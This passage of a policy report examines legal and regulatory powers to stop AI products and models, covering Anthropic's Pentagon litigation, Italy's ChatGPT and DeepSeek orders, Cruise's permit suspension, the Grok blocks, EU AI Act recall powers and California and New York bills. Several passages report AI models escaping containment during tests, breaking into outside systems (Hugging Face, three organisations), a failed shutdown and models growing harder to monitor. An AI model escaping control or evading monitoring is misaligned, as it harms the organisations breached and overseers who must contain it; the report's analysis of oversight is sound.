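On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The case was still open in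 November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and it is unclear whether the government has appealed against Lin's final judgment.

### Revenue, customers and staff

Most of the published figures are estimates of what might have happened. Anthropic told Lin's court that if the measures took full effect, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the department. It expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". By September, Anthropic said the designation had already cost it billions in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic produced that figure itself and has a reason to overestimate its losses because it is suing over them.

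The documented losses are smaller. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the company or about associating with it. The status of its government contracts is also disputed. The D.C. Circuit wrote in April that the department had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government later told Lin that the company's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

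The refusal also had commercial benefits. Amodei told employees that the public and the media saw Anthropic "as the heroes", and that its app had reached second place in the app store. In early March he announced that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, because the designation applied only to work for the department. The D.C. Circuit cited both remarks when it refused to suspend the designation, and reassuring customers had made it harder for Anthropic to persuade the judges that it needed urgent help.

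The government cited the company's revenue growth between April and June as evidence that the label did little harm. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already in force. The successful stock market listing in November likewise shows only that Anthropic survived a designation confined to military work, not that it could have survived the original boycott.

Neither Lin's judgment nor the D.C. Circuit's April order mentions anyone leaving Anthropic over the refusal, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it. Unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, Amodei was defending limits that he and his company had chosen. Anthropic described those limits as part of its founding purpose, so giving way might have angered more of its staff than refusing did.

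### Who could afford to refuse

Whether the refusal worked depends on its aim. Anthropic never agreed to let the department use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and its veto over those uses will probably hold once the department finishes removing Claude from its systems. But if the aim was to stop the military from using any AI in these ways, the courts could not help, because they had no reason to prevent the department from buying from OpenAI or anyone else.

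Court protection made Anthropic's refusal much easier to sustain, although the company had refused before it had any. The most dangerous measure was probably Hegseth's boycott. Anthropic rents its computing power from large technology companies, some of which also sell to the military. Taken literally, his order would have forced those suppliers to choose between Anthropic and the military. Lin blocked it 27 days after he announced it, and until then contractors had to decide for themselves whether it applied to them.

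Anthropic also had a product the government wanted. In April, while officials defended the designation in court, senior White House staff discussed with Amodei how they could work together on Claude Mythos. News reports from around that time said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. A supplier with an ordinary product would have been less likely to keep such relationships during a lawsuit.

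Suppose two companies each earn $200 million a year from military work, but one has total sales of $10 billion and the other $250 million. Exclusion would cost the first 2% of its revenue and the second 80%. Both could win the same judgment that Anthropic won in August and still be excluded under the 2018 law. The smaller company might run out of money before the first hearing, and a later victory might not compensate it, so it would have little practical ability to exercise its right to refuse a use.

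Larger contractors that only use Claude also have reason to be careful. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The designation doesn't require them to stop entirely, since they may still use Claude for other customers. But they would have to keep their software for military work separate from the software they use for everything else, and some will find it cheaper to drop Claude altogether.

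## Regulators that stopped an AI product: ChatGPT in Italy and Cruise in California

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, known as the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for four weeks. That October, California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, and Cruise never got them back. Both companies obeyed at once. The two agencies had an easier task than most of the veto holders described so far, because each wanted to stop one product in one place and did not need to win over the company's staff or investors.

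### The order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug might also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' credit cards. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a later decision in the same case, explains that press reports of the bug prompted an investigation, which soon widened. The authority suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data and had not properly informed the people whose data it used. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about real people, and that OpenAI did nothing to check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

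The authority's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed an urgent order on 30 March. He relied on Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which lets national authorities limit or ban a company's use of personal data. The authority's rules let the president act alone in an emergency, but the order lapses unless his colleagues ratify it within 30 days, which they did on 8 April. A machine translation of the order on Diffchecker shows that it took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and that disobeying it could bring criminal penalties as well as fines.

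Although the order did not tell OpenAI to switch anything off, the company blocked visitors from Italy because a chatbot can hardly serve people without processing their account details and what they type. OpenAI told them in a notice, which ISACA reproduces, that it had disabled ChatGPT "at the request of the Italian Garante". Altman wrote on Twitter that OpenAI thought it was following all privacy laws but would defer to the Italian government.

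OpenAI had 60 days to challenge the order in court. Instead, on 3 April it asked for a meeting, met the Garante by video two days later, and then wrote offering to cooperate. Italy's deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, publicly called the ban excessive, but he could not lift it because the Garante is independent of the government.

On 11 April the Garante set out nine conditions. It said it would suspend the ban once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by 30 April (*Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023). The table groups the conditions by subject.

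| What the Garante required | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how it trains models on their data | 30 April | Published a privacy policy on training and linked to it at registration |
| Let people object to the use of their data for training | 30 April | Put forms on its website |
| Correct false information about people or, if that was impossible, delete their data | 30 April | Offered deletion and said it was still researching correction |
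| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training | 30 April | Cited its "legitimate interest" instead |
| Ask users their age and turn minors away | 30 April | Refused under-13s and asked older minors to confirm parental consent |
| Plan a proper system for checking ages | 31 May, for use by 30 September | Listed options in May and chose an outside company, Yoti, in September |
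| Run an information campaign with content agreed in advance | 15 May | Placed an interview and newspaper notices without prior agreement |

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, though the Garante had accepted less than it asked for. OpenAI could not reliably correct the model's output about people, and a 12-year-old could gain access by entering a false date of birth. The authority still welcomed the service back "with enhanced transparency and rights for European users", according to DW.

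The worst dispute concerned the publicity campaign, which was due after ChatGPT's return. OpenAI arranged an interview with Mira Murati in *La Repubblica*, bought space in two newspapers, and offered to make an educational video with the Garante. The Garante objected strongly that nobody had consulted it, and in June it said the revised plans fell below expectations. It could in theory have banned ChatGPT again, but cutting off a whole country over a publicity campaign would have been hard to justify. OpenAI also had less reason to comply once ChatGPT was back. A regulator in this position would do better to require that the conditions it cares about most be met before the product returns.

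### VPNs, Bing and PizzaGPT

Many Italians got around the block with virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban* reported an estimate that Italian VPN traffic had risen by 400%. The estimate came from AtlasVPN, which sold VPNs and was measuring its own business, so it is weak evidence of how many ChatGPT users started using one.

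Two economists at Monash University, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), found better evidence by comparing Google searches and use of the anonymity network Tor in Italy with a weighted mix of other countries. They found a significant rise in the use of tools for bypassing the ban. They also found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two business days and then recovered, which they attributed to time spent finding a way around the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaced that paper, instead reports that less experienced programmers produced more and better code for a short while after the ban, and that experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

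People in Italy could also use OpenAI's models without a VPN. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, remained available there. An Italian developer also launched PizzaGPT, a website that sent visitors' questions to an OpenAI model through the company's interface for programmers.

Bypass was fairly widespread, but it didn't weaken the Garante's position much. The order bound OpenAI, not its users, and was meant to make OpenAI change how it handled data. OpenAI still lost ordinary Italian customers who would not install special software to use a chatbot. The bypass would have mattered far more if the Garante had been trying to stop everyone from using a dangerous capability, because a few determined users could then have defeated that purpose.

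### A fine that did not survive

The investigation continued after ChatGPT came back. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. OpenAI sued, and in March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the whole decision.

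The court ruled that the wrong authority had decided the case, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in an EU country answers mainly to that country's authority. OpenAI had no recognised EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. The Garante formally opened proceedings on 26 January 2024. On 15 February, Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European establishment.

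The Garante thought it could still punish violations that had ended, and sent Ireland only those that were continuing. The judge disagreed, relying largely on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together. In her reading, any case without a final decision has to move to the new lead authority, whether or not the violation has ended. One practical reason was that if competence depended on the type of violation, a court would have to examine the substance of a case before it knew whether the authority was entitled to decide it.

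Lawyers disagree about what happens next. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) expects the Irish authority to take up the accusations, so the file "merely changes hands". *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment, doubts that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any base there, and says that if Ireland cannot, nobody can. The critique seems right that the point is unsettled, and it suggests the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide. It is unclear whether the Garante has taken the case further.

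None of this undid the 2023 ban, which had already served its purpose. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the annulled fine was the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the launch of generative AI, but that the temporary ban had led to changes in ChatGPT within weeks. The ban achieved more than the fine, which took 19 months to impose and was annulled in court 16 months later.

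The Garante could probably not repeat the order in the same way, because OpenAI now has an Irish base and the Garante would normally have to leave the matter to the Irish data protection authority. The GDPR still allows a national authority to take urgent provisional measures for up to three months, longer than the ChatGPT ban lasted, but ADVANT Nctm stresses that this is an exception.

### DeepSeek

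On 30 January 2025 the Garante used its power to limit data processing against the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, a chatbot that millions of people had downloaded within days of its release. Two days earlier, it had announced that it had asked them what data they collected and where they stored it. The companies answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, which the Garante found wholly inadequate.

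The companies' legal argument was weak, because the GDPR covers firms anywhere that offer services, even free ones, to people in the EU. But DeepSeek's owners denied that there was anything to discuss, whereas OpenAI had joined a video call within a week. The Garante's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026) lists the order among the year's most important measures, and the Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as ongoing in March 2026.

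The Forum also calls DeepSeek "effectively excluded from the Italian market", which probably goes too far. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores a day before the order, but the website was still reachable after the order was issued. DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its models, and no authority can recall the copies people have already made. Anyone with suitable computers can run the models, and American cloud companies offer them to customers.

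However, DeepSeek later negotiated with Italy's competition authority, which closed a separate inquiry after the company promised clearer warnings about false answers. So a company can refuse one regulator's terms and accept another's, perhaps because adding a warning label costs much less than changing where and how it stores data.

### The Cruise collision and the video

Cruise needed permission from two state agencies. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued permits to test and deploy driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission decided whether they could carry paying passengers. On 10 August 2023 the commission let Cruise and its competitor Waymo charge for rides in San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had the company halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

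On the evening of 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the accident as a side collision, and the car started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres). She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise met officials the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed them video that ended when the car first stopped and did not mention the second movement. The DMV says it learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video only on 13 October. Cruise replied that it had shown the DMV the complete video at the first meeting.

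The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, published a report in January 2024 that partly reconciles the two accounts. The lawyers found that Cruise staff had tried to play the whole video in several meetings, but a bad internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly or in full. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The staff in the meetings chose to rely on the video to show it and didn't mention it themselves. The lawyers did not find that the staff had set out to deceive regulators, but they blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

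Cruise paid for that report, which is a reason for caution about its finding on intent. In November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false written report about the accident to influence a safety investigation. The false report left out the dragging, and that omission is much harder to excuse than any problem with the internet connection.

### Suspension, recall and the end of the robotaxi business

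On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The same day, the utilities commission suspended the permit it had issued to Cruise. Cruise could still test cars in California with a safety driver at the wheel.

The order had no force outside the state, but two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country, saying it needed to rebuild public trust. In November it also stopped its supervised cars and recalled the software in 950 vehicles, so that a car would stay where it was after this kind of collision. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive and a co-founder, resigned on 19 November, and another co-founder, Daniel Kan, left the next day. In December the company dismissed nine more senior people and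 cut about a quarter of its staff. These departures did not threaten the DMV's decision in the way that the OpenAI employees' letter had threatened the decision of their board, because most of the people leaving Cruise had no choice and nobody offered the whole team jobs elsewhere.

Cruise paid fines of $112,500 to the utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency and $500,000 in the criminal case. The total, about $2.1 million, was trivial compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the business. But without its permits, Cruise could not earn anything from driverless rides in the city where it had focused its efforts.

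The DMV set no time limit on the suspension and said it had told Cruise the steps for applying for reinstatement. In 2024 Cruise resumed driving in Phoenix, first with people at the wheel, and in September it sent a few cars back to the San Francisco area to map the roads. Cruise had not regained its driverless permits when General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business and use the technology for driver assistance in ordinary cars.

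General Motors blamed the end of Cruise on the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market, not on the DMV. This is credible because robotaxis had lost billions before the accident. But the competition had grown while Cruise was off the road, and by October 2024 Waymo was providing about 150,000 paid rides a week. The suspension probably hastened the end of Cruise without causing it on its own, since an owner that expected profits soon would have had good reason to wait for the permits.

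### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, to make large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia blocked it the next day. Malaysia's regulator had already sent two notices and thought the replies relied too much on users reporting abuse.

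These governments blocked Grok through internet providers, so they did not have to wait for xAI to act. As in Italy, people could get around the blocks with a VPN. In mid-January, while the blocks were in force, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, after X had added safeguards, and said it would continue to monitor the service. Indonesia followed on 1 February, after receiving a letter from X describing its measures to prevent misuse. Indonesia warned that it would test these measures and block Grok again if it found further violations. The terms were looser than the Garante's list of nine conditions, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether X had met them. But access remained conditional, and Indonesia could block Grok again within hours.

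### Why the companies complied

| Order | How long it kept the product away | Route back |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, 2023 | Four weeks | Seven conditions before return, two afterwards |
| California, Cruise, 2023 | Until the company gave up, almost 14 months later | Satisfy the DMV, with no deadline |
| Italy, DeepSeek, 2025 | Still in force in March 2026, with gaps | Answer the Garante and follow European law |
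| Malaysia, Grok, 2026 | 12 days | Show that safeguards were in place |
| Indonesia, Grok, 2026 | About three weeks | Written commitments, subject to testing |

When a company needs a permit it doesn't have, delay favors the agency, because the product stays out of use while the two sides argue and the company has to produce the evidence to settle the dispute. The DMV didn't need to understand Cruise's software; it could refuse the permits until Cruise explained it. ChatGPT needed no permit to launch in Italy, but once the Garante banned it and set conditions for its return, OpenAI was in much the same position as a permit applicant.

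Officials could also see whether the companies obeyed. Driverless cars are visible on public streets, and anyone in Rome could check whether ChatGPT opened. Physical systems also can't easily be moved to a country with more lenient rules. In 2025, for example, the Garante suspended facial recognition at Milan's Linate airport, where a central archive held biometric data on more than 24,500 passengers.

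The companies also wanted to come back. OpenAI would have risked its access to the rest of the EU, as well as Italy, if it had defied the Garante. In the same spring, authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states opened their own investigations, and the national authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. Italy alone mattered less, because it has about 59 million people, roughly 13% of the EU's population, and a company growing as fast as OpenAI could have done without them for a year.

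What the regulator asks for also matters. OpenAI could meet most of the first seven conditions with web pages, forms and a question about age. If the Garante had instead told it to delete GPT-4 and retrain the model without Italians' data, OpenAI would surely have gone to court. A permit suspension or a conditional ban is easier to use than the television regulator's power to close a station, because the agency can lift it after a few weeks.

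Competitors helped these orders hold, whereas in 2023 they weakened OpenAI's board. San Francisco still had Waymo's robotaxis after Cruise left, and Italians still had Bing. The public lost little, so few people pressed the agencies to relent, while the company under the order lost customers to competitors. A regulator can welcome this if it is worried about one company's conduct, but the same competitors defeat the order if it is worried about the technology itself.

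### Whether the orders reached the models

A sceptic could say that these cases are too easy to teach anything about dangerous AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the Italian ban, and the order did not prevent it from training a successor. DeepSeek kept publishing models in China. Each agency controlled access to a product within its jurisdiction, and the companies did the technical work elsewhere.

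This objection is mostly correct for the chatbots, though the orders had some effect abroad. The Garante asked for tools "at least" for people connecting from Italy, and OpenAI made its objection and deletion form available to users across Europe. X's change to Grok's image editing applied to all its users, not just those in Indonesia and Malaysia. But Britain, the EU and California were investigating Grok during the same weeks, so nobody can say how much the two blocks contributed. Companies often find it cheaper to run one version of a product than a separate one for each country, so a regulator in a small market can sometimes change a feature everywhere.

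European authorities have also intervened in how AI models are trained. In June 2024 the Irish authority got Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts for almost a year. The Cross-Border Data Forum reports that when Meta resumed, it gave users clearer notices and better ways to object, and removed identifying details from the data. In August 2024 the same authority went to the High Court in Dublin to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. These interventions took away some training data but did not stop the training, and Meta released new models during its pause.

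The objection is weaker for Cruise. A robotaxi company develops its software largely by driving on public streets, so the DMV slowed Cruise's development as well as its sales when it took away the company's driverless permits. Cruise's own decision to stop everywhere had an even larger effect. A language model's development does not depend on public use in this way.

Control over market access does not give a regulator direct control over a model that a company has trained but not yet offered to anyone. When OpenAI's research models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, regulators had no product to withdraw and no permit to suspend. Even if Italy had banned all of OpenAI's products that month, the agents could have kept running inside the company's research network. The ban would have worked only by threatening revenue, and OpenAI's managers would have had to decide whether Italian sales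 were worth more than the tests. The EU's AI Act includes a power to have a model withdrawn from the market, which puts sales in 27 countries at risk instead of one, but a company could still use a withdrawn model for its own research.

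## Laws that grant or omit a power to stop a frontier model

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to seek the removal of a general-purpose AI model from the market in all 27 member states. By early December it had used only the mildest of its new powers, asking companies questions. California and New York both considered bills that would have let the state step in before a dangerous model did harm, but both passed laws that mostly require companies to publish safety rules and follow them. The US federal government has no statute written for stopping a frontier model, but late in 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly asked two developers to stop a line of research.

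### The European route to a recall

The EU's AI Act sets duties for every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Makers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic" risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises them.

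The European Commission normally starts by requesting information. *Article 91* lets it ask a developer for documents and anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test the model. The office can also test one of the most advanced models to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

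The power to stop a model is in *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, under which the Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". For AI systems, the Act uses "withdrawal" to mean ending further supply and "recall" to mean getting a system that customers already have returned or disabled.

The article sets a stricter condition for a mild measure than for the strongest one. The Commission can ask for steps to reduce a systemic risk only after its own tests have raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but a withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Judges would probably still expect the Commission to try milder measures first, because EU law requires it to act proportionately. The AI Office can also open talks with the developer beforehand, and the Commission can make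 any resulting promises legally binding. These powers give the Commission the range of smaller sanctions that Braithwaite recommended.

The recall is worded as a request, but a developer that ignores it risks a fine under *Article 101* of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a company has a turnover of €40 billion and earns 15% of it in the EU, or €500 million a month. The largest possible fine would be €1.2 billion, which is less than two and a half months of its EU sales. If the disputed model brought in most of those sales and would be obsolete within a year, the company might do better by keeping it on the market and paying the fine. Daily penalties would remove that incentive. The article mentions periodic penalty payments in passing, but sets no rate for them.

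A fine is also slow, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to answer. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission act faster in an emergency by ordering interim measures, including a ban on putting a model on the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs only a provisional finding that the company has broken the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another protected public interest. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

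This interim ban is the closest thing in the European rules to the order that took ChatGPT offline in Italy, but its legal basis may be weak. The Commission adopted the regulation under two clauses of the Act that allow it to settle the details of evaluations and of proceedings for fines. Neither clause mentions an interim ban. A company that received one would surely argue that the Commission had given itself a power the EU's legislators had not granted.

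That argument would go to the EU's courts. They can review all of the Commission's decisions under the Act (*Recital 169*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the preamble), and they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Going to court doesn't automatically suspend a decision, so the company has to ask the judges for a suspension. If they refuse, its model stays off the market while the case continues.

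### What the Commission had done by December 2026

| Power | Publicly known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Information requests | A first round in August, then questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their security incidents |
| Testing a model under Article 92 | None |
| Interim ban | None |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | None |
| Formal proceedings that could lead to a fine | Reportedly in preparation |

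Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

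The incidents were OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and a case in which Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during tests and entered three organisations' systems. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

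In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Garante had banned ChatGPT ten days after a data leak, while the Commission had not opened a case more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Commission had no enforcement powers in July and the models that broke into Hugging Face were not on sale.

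The Act exempts research, and lawyers whom Constantin cites think this puts testing out of the Commission's reach. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that even models a company never releases may fall under the Act. The Act's preamble partly supports this view, because it treats only certain purely internal uses as outside the market. But if the exemption does cover testing, the Commission cannot use its strongest powers on the kind of work that has led to the most visible failures so far.

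### Staff, trade and models that stay away

On paper, the Commission can see far more than OpenAI's directors could in 2023. Under the implementing regulation, it can demand a model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that host it. It can also ask for every level of access that the company's employees have, and require the company to switch off logs that would record the inspectors' actions.

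Using that access takes specialists. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Brussels news service Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The scientific panel has 60 outside experts, most of whom have other jobs. It held a special meeting in October about models escaping control. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, and to be ready to go as far as removing models from the market.

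Access has also come late. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) appeared in September, five weeks after access requests became mandatory. A regulator that receives a model months after others started using it can still ask for its withdrawal, but by then customers depend on it and will object.

The Commission faces a risk of trade retaliation that the Garante didn't. It both decides on recalls and conducts the EU's trade negotiations, so a foreign government can use trade to punish it for a recall. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened European service companies with fees and restrictions over the EU's digital rules, naming Mistral, SAP and Spotify among others. In the model from the first section, such a threat raises C, the cost of using the veto, even if the recall would hold.

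The risk of US retaliation against a European order to stop a model depends on the case. The US government forced two Claude models offline in June 2026, so it would have had trouble defending them against a European order that same week. It would be more likely to retaliate over a model it used and trusted. European officials also hope that President Trump is less able to resist after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk describes.

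A developer can also keep a model out of Europe from the start. Meta did this in 2024 with its first Llama models that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation. Privacy law has a similar effect, according to Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026). Withholding a model cannot defeat a recall, because European customers go without the model either way. But it makes strict supervision less popular, and it may leave the Commission without a clear right to inspect the model. European hospitals and banks would also be unable to use the model to find security flaws in their own software, while attackers elsewhere might have it.

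### California drops the shutdown requirement

California came close to creating a more direct power in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than a set amount of computing power. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the training run, the model, and any modified copies the developer still controlled. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have needed a way to cut off customers who were training or running such models.

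The bill also barred a developer from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. The state's attorney general could have asked a court to order a developer to stop breaking these rules, without waiting for a disaster. Fines required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

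OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would slow innovation and could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that moving would not help a company, because the bill applied to anyone who did business in the state. He was right about the law, but the political risk of losing jobs and tax revenue remained. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not they were used in dangerous settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

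SB 1047's shutdown requirement looks more useful since OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026. The bill would have legally required the company to have a working shutdown mechanism before it started training, though it would not have fixed the one that failed.

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, in September 2025, and most of it took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks of models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. It has no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

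The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring also counts, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report it.

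SB 53 does not mention court orders to stop a model. The attorney general might seek one under California's general law against unlawful business practices, which allows injunctions. But the claim would have to rest on one of the company's legal obligations, and under SB 53 the company writes many of those itself.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

A company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to promise less. In the view of Not For Private Gain, OpenAI promised less in the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and with the EU's code of practice, a detailed guide to meeting the AI Act's duties. OpenAI kept its older Preparedness Framework in effect as company policy.

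| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the Critical level | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | No such commitment |
| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and on testing safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Judging thresholds and safeguards | A job for the internal Safety Advisory Group | The group has no such assigned role |
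| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely left out |

The table follows the critics' reading, under which the framework that regulators can most easily enforce lacks the one promise that would stop development. The framework also contains little about internal models, the kind that broke into Hugging Face two months later.

OpenAI does not seem to have answered this criticism publicly. It could fairly reply that a legal compliance document needs to contain only what the law requires, and that it still follows the stricter policy. Its early slowdown of work on Astra in August supports that reply. But OpenAI can revise the stricter policy without penalty under SB 53, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

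An earlier dispute may have made OpenAI's lawyers more careful. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused the company of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI denied the accusation and said the wording of its policy was ambiguous. Three months later, the company published the narrower document. This timing is consistent with the critics' explanation but doesn't prove it.

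The California penalty is probably too small to have caused the change alone. A $1 million fine is trivial for OpenAI, whereas the European maximum of 3% of turnover would be €900 million for a company with a turnover of €30 billion. Legislators could reduce the incentive to promise less by setting a minimum standard themselves. SB 1047 tried this with its shutdown requirement. SB 53 lists topics that a framework must address, but leaves most of the substance to the company.

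### New York and the fight over state laws

New York similarly retreated from a deployment ban within a single bill. The RAISE Act, which Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in 2025, would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The legislature passed the bill with the ban in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53.

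| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
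| Highest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

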